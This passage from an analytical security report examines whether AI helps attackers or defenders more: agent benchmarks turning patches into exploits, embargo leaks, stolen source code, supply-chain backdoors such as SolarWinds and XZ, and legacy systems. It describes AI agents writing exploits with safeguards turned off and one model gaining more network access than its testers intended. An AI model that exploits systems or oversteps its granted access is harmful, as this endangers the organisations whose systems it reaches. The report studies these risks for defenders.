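More accurate reports would help more. If 94% of reports were real vulnerabilities instead of 20%, checking would cost about $160 per vulnerability instead of about $760, and most of the remaining cost would be repair. These figures are based on assumptions, not Mozilla's accounts. AI can also do some of the checking and repair. Pesoli and Cavallaro also work for BynarIO, a security company.

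Mozilla had enough people to make the repairs, with more than 100 contributing code to its effort in spring 2026. Many open-source projects, by contrast, depend on a few volunteers. Investigating false reports leaves them less time for real ones, and handling a correct report still takes someone who understands the code.

Even Mozilla has queues of unfixed bugs, however. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, studied 2,000 bugs in Firefox's core code. Nearly all of them arrived in queues where new bugs came in at least as fast as engineers resolved old ones. Stucke calculated that handling the most severe bugs first would have cut the wait for critical ones by 59 days. But if 100 bugs arrive each week and engineers can fix only 80, reordering the work won't stop the backlog from growing by 20 each week. The study covers bugs in general,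 and urgent security flaws may move faster.

A finished fix also has to be released. Mozilla explained in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that fixes were sometimes ready weeks before they shipped. It added weekly opportunities for smaller updates, and in September it began issuing a major release every two weeks instead of every four. TechSpot reports that Mozilla initially regarded the two-week schedule as an experiment. Faster releases are especially valuable for open-source software because attackers may be able to see a fix in the public code before users receive it.

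Mosk's figures are more encouraging about repairs. Vendors in Glasswing took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still shipped half of their fixes within a day of disclosure. However, the analysis covers only disclosed flaws, which were usually disclosed once a fix was ready, so it omits flaws still waiting in private queues.

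That probably explains most of the conflict with Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic says Glasswing members found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within a month, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Either the firms were fixing many flaws without disclosing them, or most of the flaws were still waiting to be fixed.

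Users then have to install the update. Neither Mosk's data nor Anthropic's count of patches shows how many have done so, and some systems can't be patched.

### Which flaws attackers were using

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if somebody would otherwise have exploited it. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. Mosk finds that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because a smaller share of the flaws was already being exploited when the firms disclosed them.

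The number of exploited flaws didn't change, though. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't known to be using. Mosk interprets this to mean that Mythos helped defenders find flaws before attackers did. But attackers might never have found most of these flaws or bothered to exploit them.

If defenders were removing flaws that attackers would have used, we might expect the number of exploited flaws to fall eventually. It may not have fallen yet because attackers' tools were improving too, in which case the number would have risen without the extra fixes. Exploited flaws are also rare, so a modest change would take a long time to detect. Public catalogues also miss attacks that nobody has detected.

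The Glasswing firms gained a better model, but both they and the Chinese vendors could read their own code, so source access doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Mozilla's source was public, and Mozilla's advantages over outsiders were early access to Mythos, engineers who knew the code, and the power to change it. Neither case shows how attackers would have done without the source, but in earlier tests on Windows, agents found serious flaws from binaries alone.

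The best indication in these records comes from comparing Glasswing firms' own teams with the outside researchers who report flaws to them. The outsiders had no access to Mythos and, for products such as Windows, generally no source code. The firms' teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to 32, while reports from outsiders roughly tripled. Most of the increase in outside reports came from people who hadn't been credited with any vulnerability in 2024. Some outside reports were about open-source products such as the Linux kernel, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to people working without the code.

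## How attackers come to have the same information

Attackers can learn much of what a product's owner knows without breaking in. They can read the open-source parts of a closed-source product, work backwards from its patches to the flaws they fix, and pick up hints about flaws that nobody has published yet. Some do break in and steal the source code.

### Public code inside private products

Black Duck audits companies' code, often for a buyer before a merger. Its *2026 OSSRA Report* covers 947 commercial codebases that it examined between November 2024 and October 2025. Black Duck found open-source components in 98% of them, and the average application had 1,180 such components, up from 911 a year earlier. Companies that commission an audit may not be typical, and Black Duck sells tools for managing open-source components. But even if the true average were half as high, an attacker could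 read the source code of hundreds of components in the average application.

Not all of those parts are useful to an attacker. A bank might use a library only to produce monthly reports for its staff, and that library would never receive requests from outsiders. But if an attacker can work out that the bank's website uses a certain library to handle logins, they can search that library for flaws on their own computers, so the bank's information advantage covers only the code it wrote itself.

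The WordPress plugin examined by Otto, the reporter who found a flaw in six hours without any coding experience, is this kind of public component. A free AI model even helped him choose what to search. It steered him towards plugins that manage files, which were popular enough to matter but had received less scrutiny than something like Linux. An outside company confirmed the flaw 24 hours after he reported it.

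An attacker can use this flaw only by tricking a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change, and Otto doubts it will cause widespread harm. We also can't tell from one success how many other beginners would fail.

Attackers already favour this kind of software. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that content management systems such as WordPress accounted for a third of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Better record-keeping may explain part of that share, since companies specialising in WordPress security have been registering many more plugin flaws.

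### Working backwards from a patch

When a vendor fixes a flaw in a shipped product, it has to send customers the repaired program, and anyone with both versions can compare them to look for the flaw. *CyberBinGym* tested how well AI agents do this, using 100 past memory flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agents received stripped binaries from before and after each update, with no source code or description of the flaw. Half of the updates changed more than 1,000 lines of source code, so the fix was often hard to spot.

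An agent recovered a flaw if it produced an input that made the old version fail but not the new one. To exploit a flaw, it had to read a secret file on a separate system running the old version. The researchers checked each success for cheating.

| Agent | Flaws recovered, of 100 | Flaws exploited, of 100 | Gap in percentage points | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | 68 | $28 |
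| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | 79 | $15 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | 64 | $38 |

To see how much the patch helped, the researchers ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the patched version. Codex recovered 11 flaws with the old version alone and 18 with both, and the number of exploits rose from two to five. Chance could easily explain the increase in exploits, but probably not the increase in recovered flaws.

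The researchers also reviewed all 26 successful exploits. In 17, the agent directly used a difference between the two versions. In four others, Codex rejected the patched flaw as too weak to be useful and searched for a better one.

A written description added little once the agents had the patch, probably because the patch already contained most of the same information. On 50 tasks, Kimi recovered slightly more flaws with a description and Codex slightly fewer.

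The 20% exploit rate may be too high for well-built software, because the main test left out several standard protections. When the researchers turned these on, Codex repeated only two of its 20 exploits, though some failures may have been due to chance. But an attacker can try many patches. At $28 per attempt, each working exploit would cost about $1,400 even if only two in 100 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. But the researchers ran their agents with the safeguards off, and the public versions would probably refuse many of these tasks.

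### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Google and VulnCheck, which both sell security services, publish figures on how soon attackers exploit real flaws. Google's figures come from its threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant. VulnCheck measures from the day a flaw appears in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
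|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: mean time from patch to exploitation | 63 days | −1 day | −7 days (estimate) | Not given |
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to known exploitation | Not given | Not given | 120 days | 80 days |
| VulnCheck: share of exploited flaws already in use by publication day | Not given | 24% | 29% | 23% |

The 2025 estimate in Google's row appears in Kutscher (2026), *M-Trends 2026*, and the earlier values appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. VulnCheck's 2024 share comes from Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 2026*.

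A few very early attacks can pull the mean down to −7 days even if most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch, one on the day of its patch, and three others 10, 20 and 35 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 10 days after the patch. A negative mean is a sign that attackers are using many zero-days, which they found without help from a patch. We can learn little from it about how fast they work from patches.

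About three quarters of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 had no known exploitation until after the day they were published. The median delay fell by a third, which is consistent with attackers getting faster at using published information.

But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in VulnCheck's figures for the previous two years, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. If attackers had been using AI to turn patches into exploits on a large scale, the number of flaws exploited within 31 days should have gone up.

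The figure may have gone up since June, when VulnCheck's data end. The data don't cover the NCSC-reported rise in AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses, which came later, and evidence of exploitation often surfaces late.

In September, Schneier (2026) agreed with Microsoft that the time available for patching had shrunk to "immediately". That is stricter than VulnCheck's median would suggest, but it's reasonable advice for an important system, because its owner can't predict which flaws attackers will exploit in the first month. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security.

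### Hints about unpublished flaws

Open-source maintainers often discuss a fix in public before they release it. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, shared a fix for an OCaml web library. Willison (2026) quotes him saying that his website received probes for the same type of flaw within about ten minutes of sharing it. He would normally have expected the release to take up to a week or two.

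The probes could have been a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly test websites for this type of flaw, which lets outsiders request files that the site's owner doesn't mean to publish.

Madhavapeddy also gave AI agents only a vague description of the flaw to see whether they could find it. Claude Fable refused, but according to the newsletter tl;dr sec, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as saying he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the public patch, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". This was one flaw of a familiar type in one library, and a subtler flaw in a larger program might take much longer to find.

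A hint can more than make up for not having the source code. Suppose a search without the source takes four times as long, but the attacker learns from a rumour which hundredth of the program contains the flaw. The attacker then needs only a twenty-fifth of the time that someone with the source and no hint would need. The attacker also knows that a flaw exists, so has less reason to give up early.

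Old publications can serve as hints too. Schneier quotes a researcher who directed a coding agent to a paper about a voting equipment flaw that had been public for nearly four years. With the agent's help, the researcher used the flaw to analyse how people had voted in Georgia's May 2026 primary, without examining any source code.

### Private disclosure periods

Maintainers usually keep a reported flaw secret until a fix is ready. This period, called an embargo, gives them time to test the fix and gives the organisations that distribute the software time to prepare updates. If a vague description is enough for an attacker to find the flaw, an embargo can fail even when nobody leaks the technical details.

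An embargo on two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, failed in October 2026. The flaws' identifiers began circulating on online forums, and Willison reports that exploits were in circulation by the night before the fixes came out. An identifier is only a serial number, so other information may have leaked as well.

Maintainers had been debating the problem since April in a mailing-list thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with AI because he assumed others could easily find it too. His projects allow at most 90 days of secrecy, but they were receiving so many reports that they were struggling to handle them all in private. Tarreau (2026) was increasingly treating such flaws as already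 public. In May, Coopersmith listed the maintainers of the Linux kernel and several widely used DNS servers among those who seemed to agree.

Echo's three models mostly found different issues, so it's doubtful that everyone with an AI model will find the same flaw. But if enough people are looking, at least one will probably find it, even if it isn't obvious. If each of 50 searchers has an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, there's a 92% chance that at least one will. Once a rumour about it spreads, they will all be looking in the same place.

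Shorter embargoes leave less time for a leak or a second discovery, but also less time to test the fix. Many maintainers would find it hard to go faster. In a discussion that Willison quotes, the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, said his project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. He was also waiting three to four weeks for official identifiers that used to take two or three days, so he released fixes without them.

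Vendors of closed products have an advantage because they can discuss and test a fix internally, and attackers see nothing until the update ships.

### Stolen source code

F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of products that direct and protect network traffic for large organisations. The Hacker News' *F5 breach exposes BIG-IP source code* (2025) reports that F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that attackers had broken into its systems. F5 announced the breach on 15 October, after the US Department of Justice requested a delay. It blamed a nation state. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that the attackers had links to China and had been in the network for at least 12 months.

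The attackers took some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 hadn't yet disclosed. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerabilities in F5 BIG-IP Products* adds that they took design documents, internal test cases and records of crashes. Beazley sells security services, but if its account is right, the attackers got nearly everything F5 could have given an AI agent for a white-box test. The notes on unfixed flaws would also have saved them from having to find those flaws themselves.

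The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the stolen code could give the attackers a "technical advantage", including in finding new zero-days (quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01*, 2025). A week after the announcement, F5 reported in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that it had seen no exploitation of the flaws in the stolen files. It had released fixes for the serious flaws, and customers had downloaded those fixes 24,000 times.

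On the day F5 announced the breach, it also disclosed flaws, including one that it believed attackers could use only to disrupt the product. In March 2026, the company learned that attackers could run their own commands through that flaw, and raised its severity score to 9.8 out of 10. CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. The October patch stopped the attack, so customers who installed it promptly may have avoided it.

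F5 didn't say when the exploitation began, and after October anyone could have compared the patched and unpatched versions, so the case doesn't show whether the thieves used what they had stolen. It is clearer evidence about defenders, because F5 had the source, the design documents and its own engineers, and still took five months to discover how dangerous the flaw was.

### Organisations that closed their code

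Two organisations that used to publish their code closed it in spring 2026 and gave AI as a reason. Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, did so in April. Its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that publishing code was increasingly like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He added that Cal.com had trouble telling what was secure because each AI security product found different flaws.

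Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports that NHS England, which runs England's public health service, told staff to make all source code private by default from 11 May. Any exception needed formal approval. Neowin's *Is this the end?* quotes a senior technical employee as saying that most of the code would come down "until we're on top of that risk". According to Willison (2026), the decision followed reports of vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing.

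Three days after the deadline, the British government published contrary guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which recommends keeping code open by default. According to the guidance, publishing code doesn't create weaknesses but can "modestly" reduce attackers' uncertainty and speed up their analysis, and AI may increase this effect.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

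The usual objection to relying on secret code goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military communications in the nineteenth century. He held that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but F5 can't replace millions of lines of BIG-IP code just because someone has stolen a copy.

Kerckhoffs's principle warns against depending on a secret design, but it doesn't imply that secrecy is useless. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) accepts that hiding how a system works can help protect it. A cipher can meet Kerckhoffs's standard because its designers can put the whole secret into a short key. Ordinary software, however, contains undiscovered flaws, so making the code harder to search still has some value. An owner can keep the code private while searching and repairing it as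 if it were public.

FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) points out that even when source code is hidden, attackers can still analyse running systems, their interfaces, their open-source components and any binaries. FSFE campaigns for free software, but the tests on compiled programs support its point about binaries. That point is weaker for hosted services, where attackers have no binary.

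Eden (2026), in *NHS goes to war against open source*, argues that closing the code comes too late because others have already copied it. That is true of the old code, but the copies go out of date. If an organisation rewrites a fifth of its code each year, about half of the copied code will still be in use after three years. Anderson expected most of the flaws that matter to be in new code, which the copies don't include. At Cal.com, the code in use had already diverged from the public version, with major rewrites of how it handles logins and data. It's FOSS uses this to criticise the decision to close the code, but it also means that attackers with the public copy don't have some of the most sensitive code.

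It's FOSS also objects that Cal.com treats AI purely as an attacker's tool, when the company could use the same tools on its own code. Cal.com had been working with Strix, a company that develops open-source AI security agents and so has an interest in both open source and AI testing. *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026), Strix's reply to the announcement, describes Strix's product as the kind of technology that Cal.com was worried about. An owner can also run such tools on private code, so their existence isn't by itself a reason to publish the code.

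A better argument for publishing is that outsiders find flaws and report them, as OpenAI did with Firefox. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and benefits from openness, argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that open projects can spread the work of finding, checking, coordinating and distributing fixes across a community. The argument is convincing for finding flaws but less so for coordination, since the OCaml and PHP cases suggest that involving more people before a fix is ready creates more chances for a leak. A small project that few outsiders examine also loses little help if it stops publishing.

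Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, criticise NHS England for publishing no threat model and no evidence that closing its code removed any meaningful advantage for attackers. They wrote for the Open Source Security Foundation, which has an obvious preference for open code, but an organisation that gives up outside scrutiny should be able to explain which attacks it expects to prevent. Those attacks will differ between a patient-booking service that runs only on NHS servers and a tool that other hospitals download.

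The benefit of closing the code also depends on what the owner does afterwards. Under Anderson's equivalence result, an organisation gains nothing from secrecy if its own testers work without the source too. NHS England could gain something if it uses the delay to search its code with AI and fix the flaws it finds. If it only makes the code private, the flaws will still be there when somebody steals a copy or learns to find them without one.

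## Supply chains and legacy systems

A hospital that buys a patient-records system usually receives binaries, a manual and a support contract. The supplier keeps the source code, the design documents and the tools needed to build the program. If the hospital suspects a flaw, it can report the flaw and wait for an update. Access to the code and documents therefore protects the hospital only to the extent that the supplier uses it to find and fix flaws.

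### Operators without the source

CISA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), a joint report with DARPA, the National Security Agency and a Pentagon research office, argues that for decades manufacturers have invested far more in producing software than in understanding it. As a result, organisations that run power grids, railways or weapons deploy software without knowing how it will behave in abnormal or hostile conditions.

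Operators instead rely on monitoring, lists of components, and suppliers' assurances about how the software is developed. The agencies consider these useful but not enough for critical infrastructure. They also say that legal and policy obstacles keep operators from examining purchased software in depth. They don't name the obstacles, but licence terms that forbid decompilation are probably among them.

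Attackers can ignore those terms, and some may have seen the source code. The agencies point out that Russia has demanded details of software in exchange for access to its market, and that China requires security reviews of software that might affect national security. A foreign government could therefore know more about a control system than the American utility that runs it. But the agencies give no example of an attack that used knowledge gained this way, and their report is partly a request for research money.

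Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) describes a workshop where the vast majority of experts thought tools for understanding software could improve 10- to 100-fold or more. They blamed many non-technical issues for the slow progress. Fifteen months after the agencies' report, NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) still presented the gap as a major risk.

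### Flawed parts and sabotaged parts

A purchased product can be dangerous because someone made an honest mistake in a component or tampered with it. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, was a mistake. It let attackers steal sensitive data from servers, and the fix was simple. But many products, including industrial control systems, contained OpenSSL. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that their users had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the product, and never got the fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

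Reading the source code could have revealed Heartbleed, but not the best-documented case of tampering, the 2020 attack on customers of SolarWinds, whose Orion product monitors company networks. The attackers broke into SolarWinds' build system, which compiles the source code into the program customers receive. *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds brought in to investigate, explains that a malicious program waited for Orion to be compiled, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards.

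SolarWinds digitally signed the backdoored software and sent it out as a normal update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The company said in a regulatory filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), that the backdoor was in updates released between March and June 2020 and "was not present in the source code repository". Nearly 18,000 customers may have received it, according to Krebs on Security (2020), which cites the same filing.

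An AI agent could have read every line of Orion's official source code without finding the backdoor. The file's signature didn't reveal it either, because it showed only that the file came from SolarWinds. But customers had the binary, which contained the backdoor. When CrowdStrike decompiled a backdoored copy, the output closely resembled the code the attackers had inserted.

So the binary was better evidence than the source in this case, but a customer would still have needed a reason to search a large product from a trusted supplier. Current agents don't find backdoors reliably, and the best ones found only about half of them in Quesma's tests. An agent might do better if it compared each update with the previous version and had to account for every change.

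SolarWinds, unlike its customers, could also have compiled the same source on a separate, clean machine and compared the two programs. This works only if the same source always produces the same binary, which takes some engineering. But this benefit of having the source doesn't depend on finding mistakes in it.

Open-source projects have the same weakness. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. In a message hosted by Openwall (2024), he reported that part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository. In *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, Kovacs (2026) reports that an attacker used a developer's account in October 2026 to replace the released binaries of a tool from the cloud company OVHcloud with a program that steals secrets.

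Fast updating can make such attacks worse. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 attack on OPSShield, which makes security software for web-hosting servers. The attacker uploaded fake updates, and about 2,950 customer servers installed them in little more than an hour. The updates ran with full control of each server and collected passwords and keys.

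The attacker had ordered a free trial of the product the day before to study how it worked. OPSShield says about ten hours passed between the first probe and the fake update. It attributes this speed to AI tools but offers no direct evidence that the attacker used any. Meanwhile, OPSShield had its own code and server logs but still didn't know how the attacker had got in.

Waiting a few hours before installing updates would have protected a customer from this attack, but not from the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months. A short delay probably does little harm to most organisations, unless attackers are already using the flaw that the update fixes.

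### What a component list shows

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components inside a product, ideally with their versions. When somebody announces a flaw in a library, an operator can check the SBOMs to see which products contain that library. Without SBOMs, the operator has to ask every supplier or analyse the binaries.

In March 2017, the maintainers of Apache Struts, an open-source component for building websites, announced a serious flaw. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, could read the Struts source code and had the patch, but it lacked an accurate inventory of its software. It patched its systems within days but missed one old web application, because it relied on employees to remember which software ran where. An attack began in May, and Equifax took about eleven weeks to notice it. The attackers took records on some 148 million Americans.

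A list is much less useful in other cases.

| Problem | What an accurate list gives the operator | What the operator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw in a listed component, as at Equifax | The products to check | A patch, and someone to install it |
| Known flaw inside a supplier's product, as with Heartbleed | A reason to call the supplier | The supplier's rebuilt product |
| Unknown flaw in the supplier's own code | Nothing | Someone to find the flaw |
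| Tampering during the build, as with Orion | Nothing, because the listed components are the same | A check of the binary itself |

Even for known flaws, a component list doesn't show whether the product ever runs the flawed part, so an operator may rush to fix something harmless. According to the US agencies, suppliers also often describe components vaguely or leave them out, so evaluators skip parts that matter.

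*New kinds of tools for maintaining and sustaining software and firmware* (Bratus, 2025) describes a DARPA programme to add information to these lists so that operators can sort and fix flaws faster. Bratus used to run programmes at DARPA. Better lists will shorten the search for affected products, but operators will still depend on suppliers for repairs.

### Software nobody can rebuild

Sometimes the supplier can't make the repair either, because the source is lost or the people who understood it have retired. Help Net Security's *Researchers aim to improve code patching in embedded systems* quotes a Purdue University researcher as saying that many trucks, aircraft and medical devices run old code for which neither the source nor the original build tools are available.

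Missing build tools can be nearly as bad as missing source code. If engineers compile old code with a modern compiler, the new program may do the same calculations but differ from the old one almost everywhere. It may no longer work with the hardware or software around it, so they have to retest the entire system. Bratus compares updating a compiled program to tearing down and rebuilding a house to remodel one room.

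The US government publishes unusually detailed figures about its old systems. In 2025, its Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 69 of them and identified the 11 most in need of modernisation.

| US federal systems | Figure |
|---|---|
| Old systems reviewed | 69 |
| Most in need of modernisation | 11 |
| Of those 11, written in outdated languages | 8 |
| Of those 11, running with known vulnerabilities | 7 |
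| Of those 11, using unsupported hardware or software | 4 |

The 11 critical legacy systems that GAO identified as needing modernisation are 23 to 60 years old, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. An Education Department system uses COBOL, a language from around 1960 that few available workers can maintain, according to FEDmanager's *GAO*. Only three agencies had documented modernisation plans that followed good practice, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*.

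At least seven of the 69 systems had known flaws. The 11 were the worst cases, so seven in 11 is not a reliable estimate for old systems in general. The figures don't cover hospitals or factories, which could be better or worse.

GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) reports that the federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. Many of those systems are modern, but this leaves relatively little money to replace the older ones.

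Devices can also stay in use after their security updates end. In February 2026, British and American agencies warned through IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, that state-backed attackers were exploiting unsupported firewalls, routers and similar devices. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to find and replace such devices within 12 to 18 months (Paganini (2026), in *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices*). Some may therefore legitimately stay in use until August 2027.

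Other equipment has a patch available but can't easily be shut down to install it. A power plant may have to wait for planned maintenance, and a hospital can't restart a ventilator while a patient is using it. If the wait is long, attackers can exploit the flaw as an N-day for months, even when the vendor released the patch promptly.

### Attempts to restore the defender's knowledge

DARPA launched its Assured Micropatching programme in 2019 to repair old binaries without their source code. Engineers already did this by hand, but DARPA described the work as slow, with little assurance that the system would still work afterwards. The tools decompile only the part of the binary that contains the flaw. An engineer edits the readable code, and the tools turn the edit into a small change to the original binary. In one team's results from 2021, the average patch changed four instructions.

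Other tools then compare the program before and after the change and identify every situation where its behavior differs. The engineer checks that these differences are intended. This makes up for some of the missing documents, because the old program serves as the specification for everything the patch isn't supposed to change.

The researchers tried the tools on truck electronics, including an engine controller from the manufacturer Cummins. DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) reports that the time to test and deploy a patched system fell from months to days. This is DARPA's description of its own programme, and it omits how many patches the teams attempted and how many failed. The patches were also for known flaws, which somebody had to find first.

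*Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation* (2022) explains why it helps to work on small parts of a program. The researchers could decompile and recompile 70% to 89% of individual functions, but only 1.7% of whole programs. Whole programs fail more often because every function has to recompile. If each of 20 functions independently has an 80% chance of recompiling, all 20 succeed about 1% of the time.

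The researchers then gave decompiled functions to two automatic repair tools, which between them stopped 85 of 148 flaws in programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge. With the full source, the tools did about equally well, and sometimes worse. This rare comparison of repair with and without source suggests that lacking source can make little difference. But the programs were artificial, and the tools were much weaker than today's AI agents, which might make better use of the source.

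Another DARPA programme, *TRACTOR*, aims to translate old C code into the Rust that a skilled programmer would write. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause memory errors, so a successful translation would remove a whole class of flaws, much as a proof does.

Intel, one of the programme's contractors, tested its translation tool on 80 small C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines and published the results in August 2026 (Arvinte and Cornelius, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*). With GPT-5.4, 70 of the translated projects passed all their tests, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 did.

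They also translated a program of about 112,000 lines without using its tests. The translation cost around $2,500, or about 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 pieces. It compiled, but some commands crashed immediately, partly because the model had left some functions as empty placeholders. A developer spent eight hours and $6.50 in AI use fixing the problems they found. The program then ran its benchmark without crashing, and one command's output matched the original exactly. Other commands may still contain errors.

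Old code often has poor tests, so Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write new ones for 68 small libraries. The tests covered a median of 91% of each library's branches, at a median cost of $4.20. They were as useful for translating code as tests written by experts. However, tests derived from old code can reproduce its mistakes, as can specifications drafted from code.

The translation tool needs source code, so it can't help a hospital that has only binaries. It is also less suitable for the software inside devices, because code that controls hardware directly has to bypass some of Rust's safety checks, and some devices can't run Rust.

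### Do attackers gain most against late adopters?

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on organisations that patch slowly, depend on old software and have few security staff. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. The paper argues that most such organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI lets attackers make each attempt with less effort, many more of these organisations become worth attacking.

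Suppose, for example, that a successful attack earns $20,000, and that an attempt succeeds 5% of the time against a late adopter and 0.5% of the time against a well-defended organisation of the same size. The table gives the attacker's average profit per attempt.

| Cost of an attempt | Late adopter | Well-defended organisation |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,900 |
| $200 | $800 | −$100 |
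| $20 | $980 | $80 |

When the cost falls from $2,000 to $200, only the late adopter becomes a profitable target. At $20, both are profitable, but the late adopter is much more so. These numbers are invented, but $200 is plausible because GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against the AI Security Institute's simulated network had a median cost of about $168.

The calculation also assumes that both organisations have equally valuable data. A large software company may have a hundred times as much to steal, or give attackers access to thousands of customers. Late adopters could therefore make up most of the new victims while the most capable attackers still gain more from attacking the leading companies.

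The paper's evidence comes from surveys and past attacks. In 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch, the WannaCry malware spread through hundreds of thousands of Windows computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. WannaCry and the Equifax attack show that slow patching was dangerous before modern AI, but not that AI increases the danger most for slow organisations.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 is better evidence, since the agency thought the victims had neglected the basics. That is what the paper predicted a year earlier. To establish that attackers gain most against late adopters, researchers would need break-in rates for early and late adopters, before and after attackers began using AI. VulnCheck's figures can't settle this because they count exploited flaws, not how many organisations were attacked through each one.

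### Defending without source code

AI can also help late adopters, sometimes without source code. GPT-6 Astra worked out what most of the unfamiliar binaries in SRE-Bench did for an average of $13.50 each, which any hospital could afford. Hospitals that own the same device could share the cost of searching it for flaws. A hospital that finds one can turn off the affected feature or block access to it while waiting for the supplier's fix.

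This approach is promising, but no published study seems to show late adopters using it to find and close flaws in bought software. SRE-Bench's programs were fairly small, the public version of Astra refused many tasks on safety grounds, and a licence may forbid the analysis.

AI tools may help more with inventory and monitoring. An agent that reads network traffic and system logs could have found Equifax's forgotten application. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage in monitoring, because they control the network and attackers have to do something visible to reach their goal. But every organisation's network is different, so these tools are harder to install than a code reviewer that works on any program in a common language.

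Isolation doesn't require source code either. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate network that only a few computers can reach, so a flaw in the scanner matters much less. Relying too heavily on isolation is risky, though. In the AI Security Institute's test, a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra more access than the institute intended. Real networks contain setup mistakes too, although many also have someone monitoring them.

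Operators also buy the software that isolates and monitors their networks. Orion was a monitoring tool, and cPGuard was a security product. Firewalls, which keep networks apart, are among the unsupported devices that state-backed attackers exploit. An operator that buys another defensive product also adds a supplier whose code it can't inspect.

The main obstacle for late adopters may be getting the work done. Years before the 2017 attack on Equifax, auditors had advised the company to keep an accurate inventory and install patches automatically, but it still hadn't carried out the recommendations when the attackers arrived.
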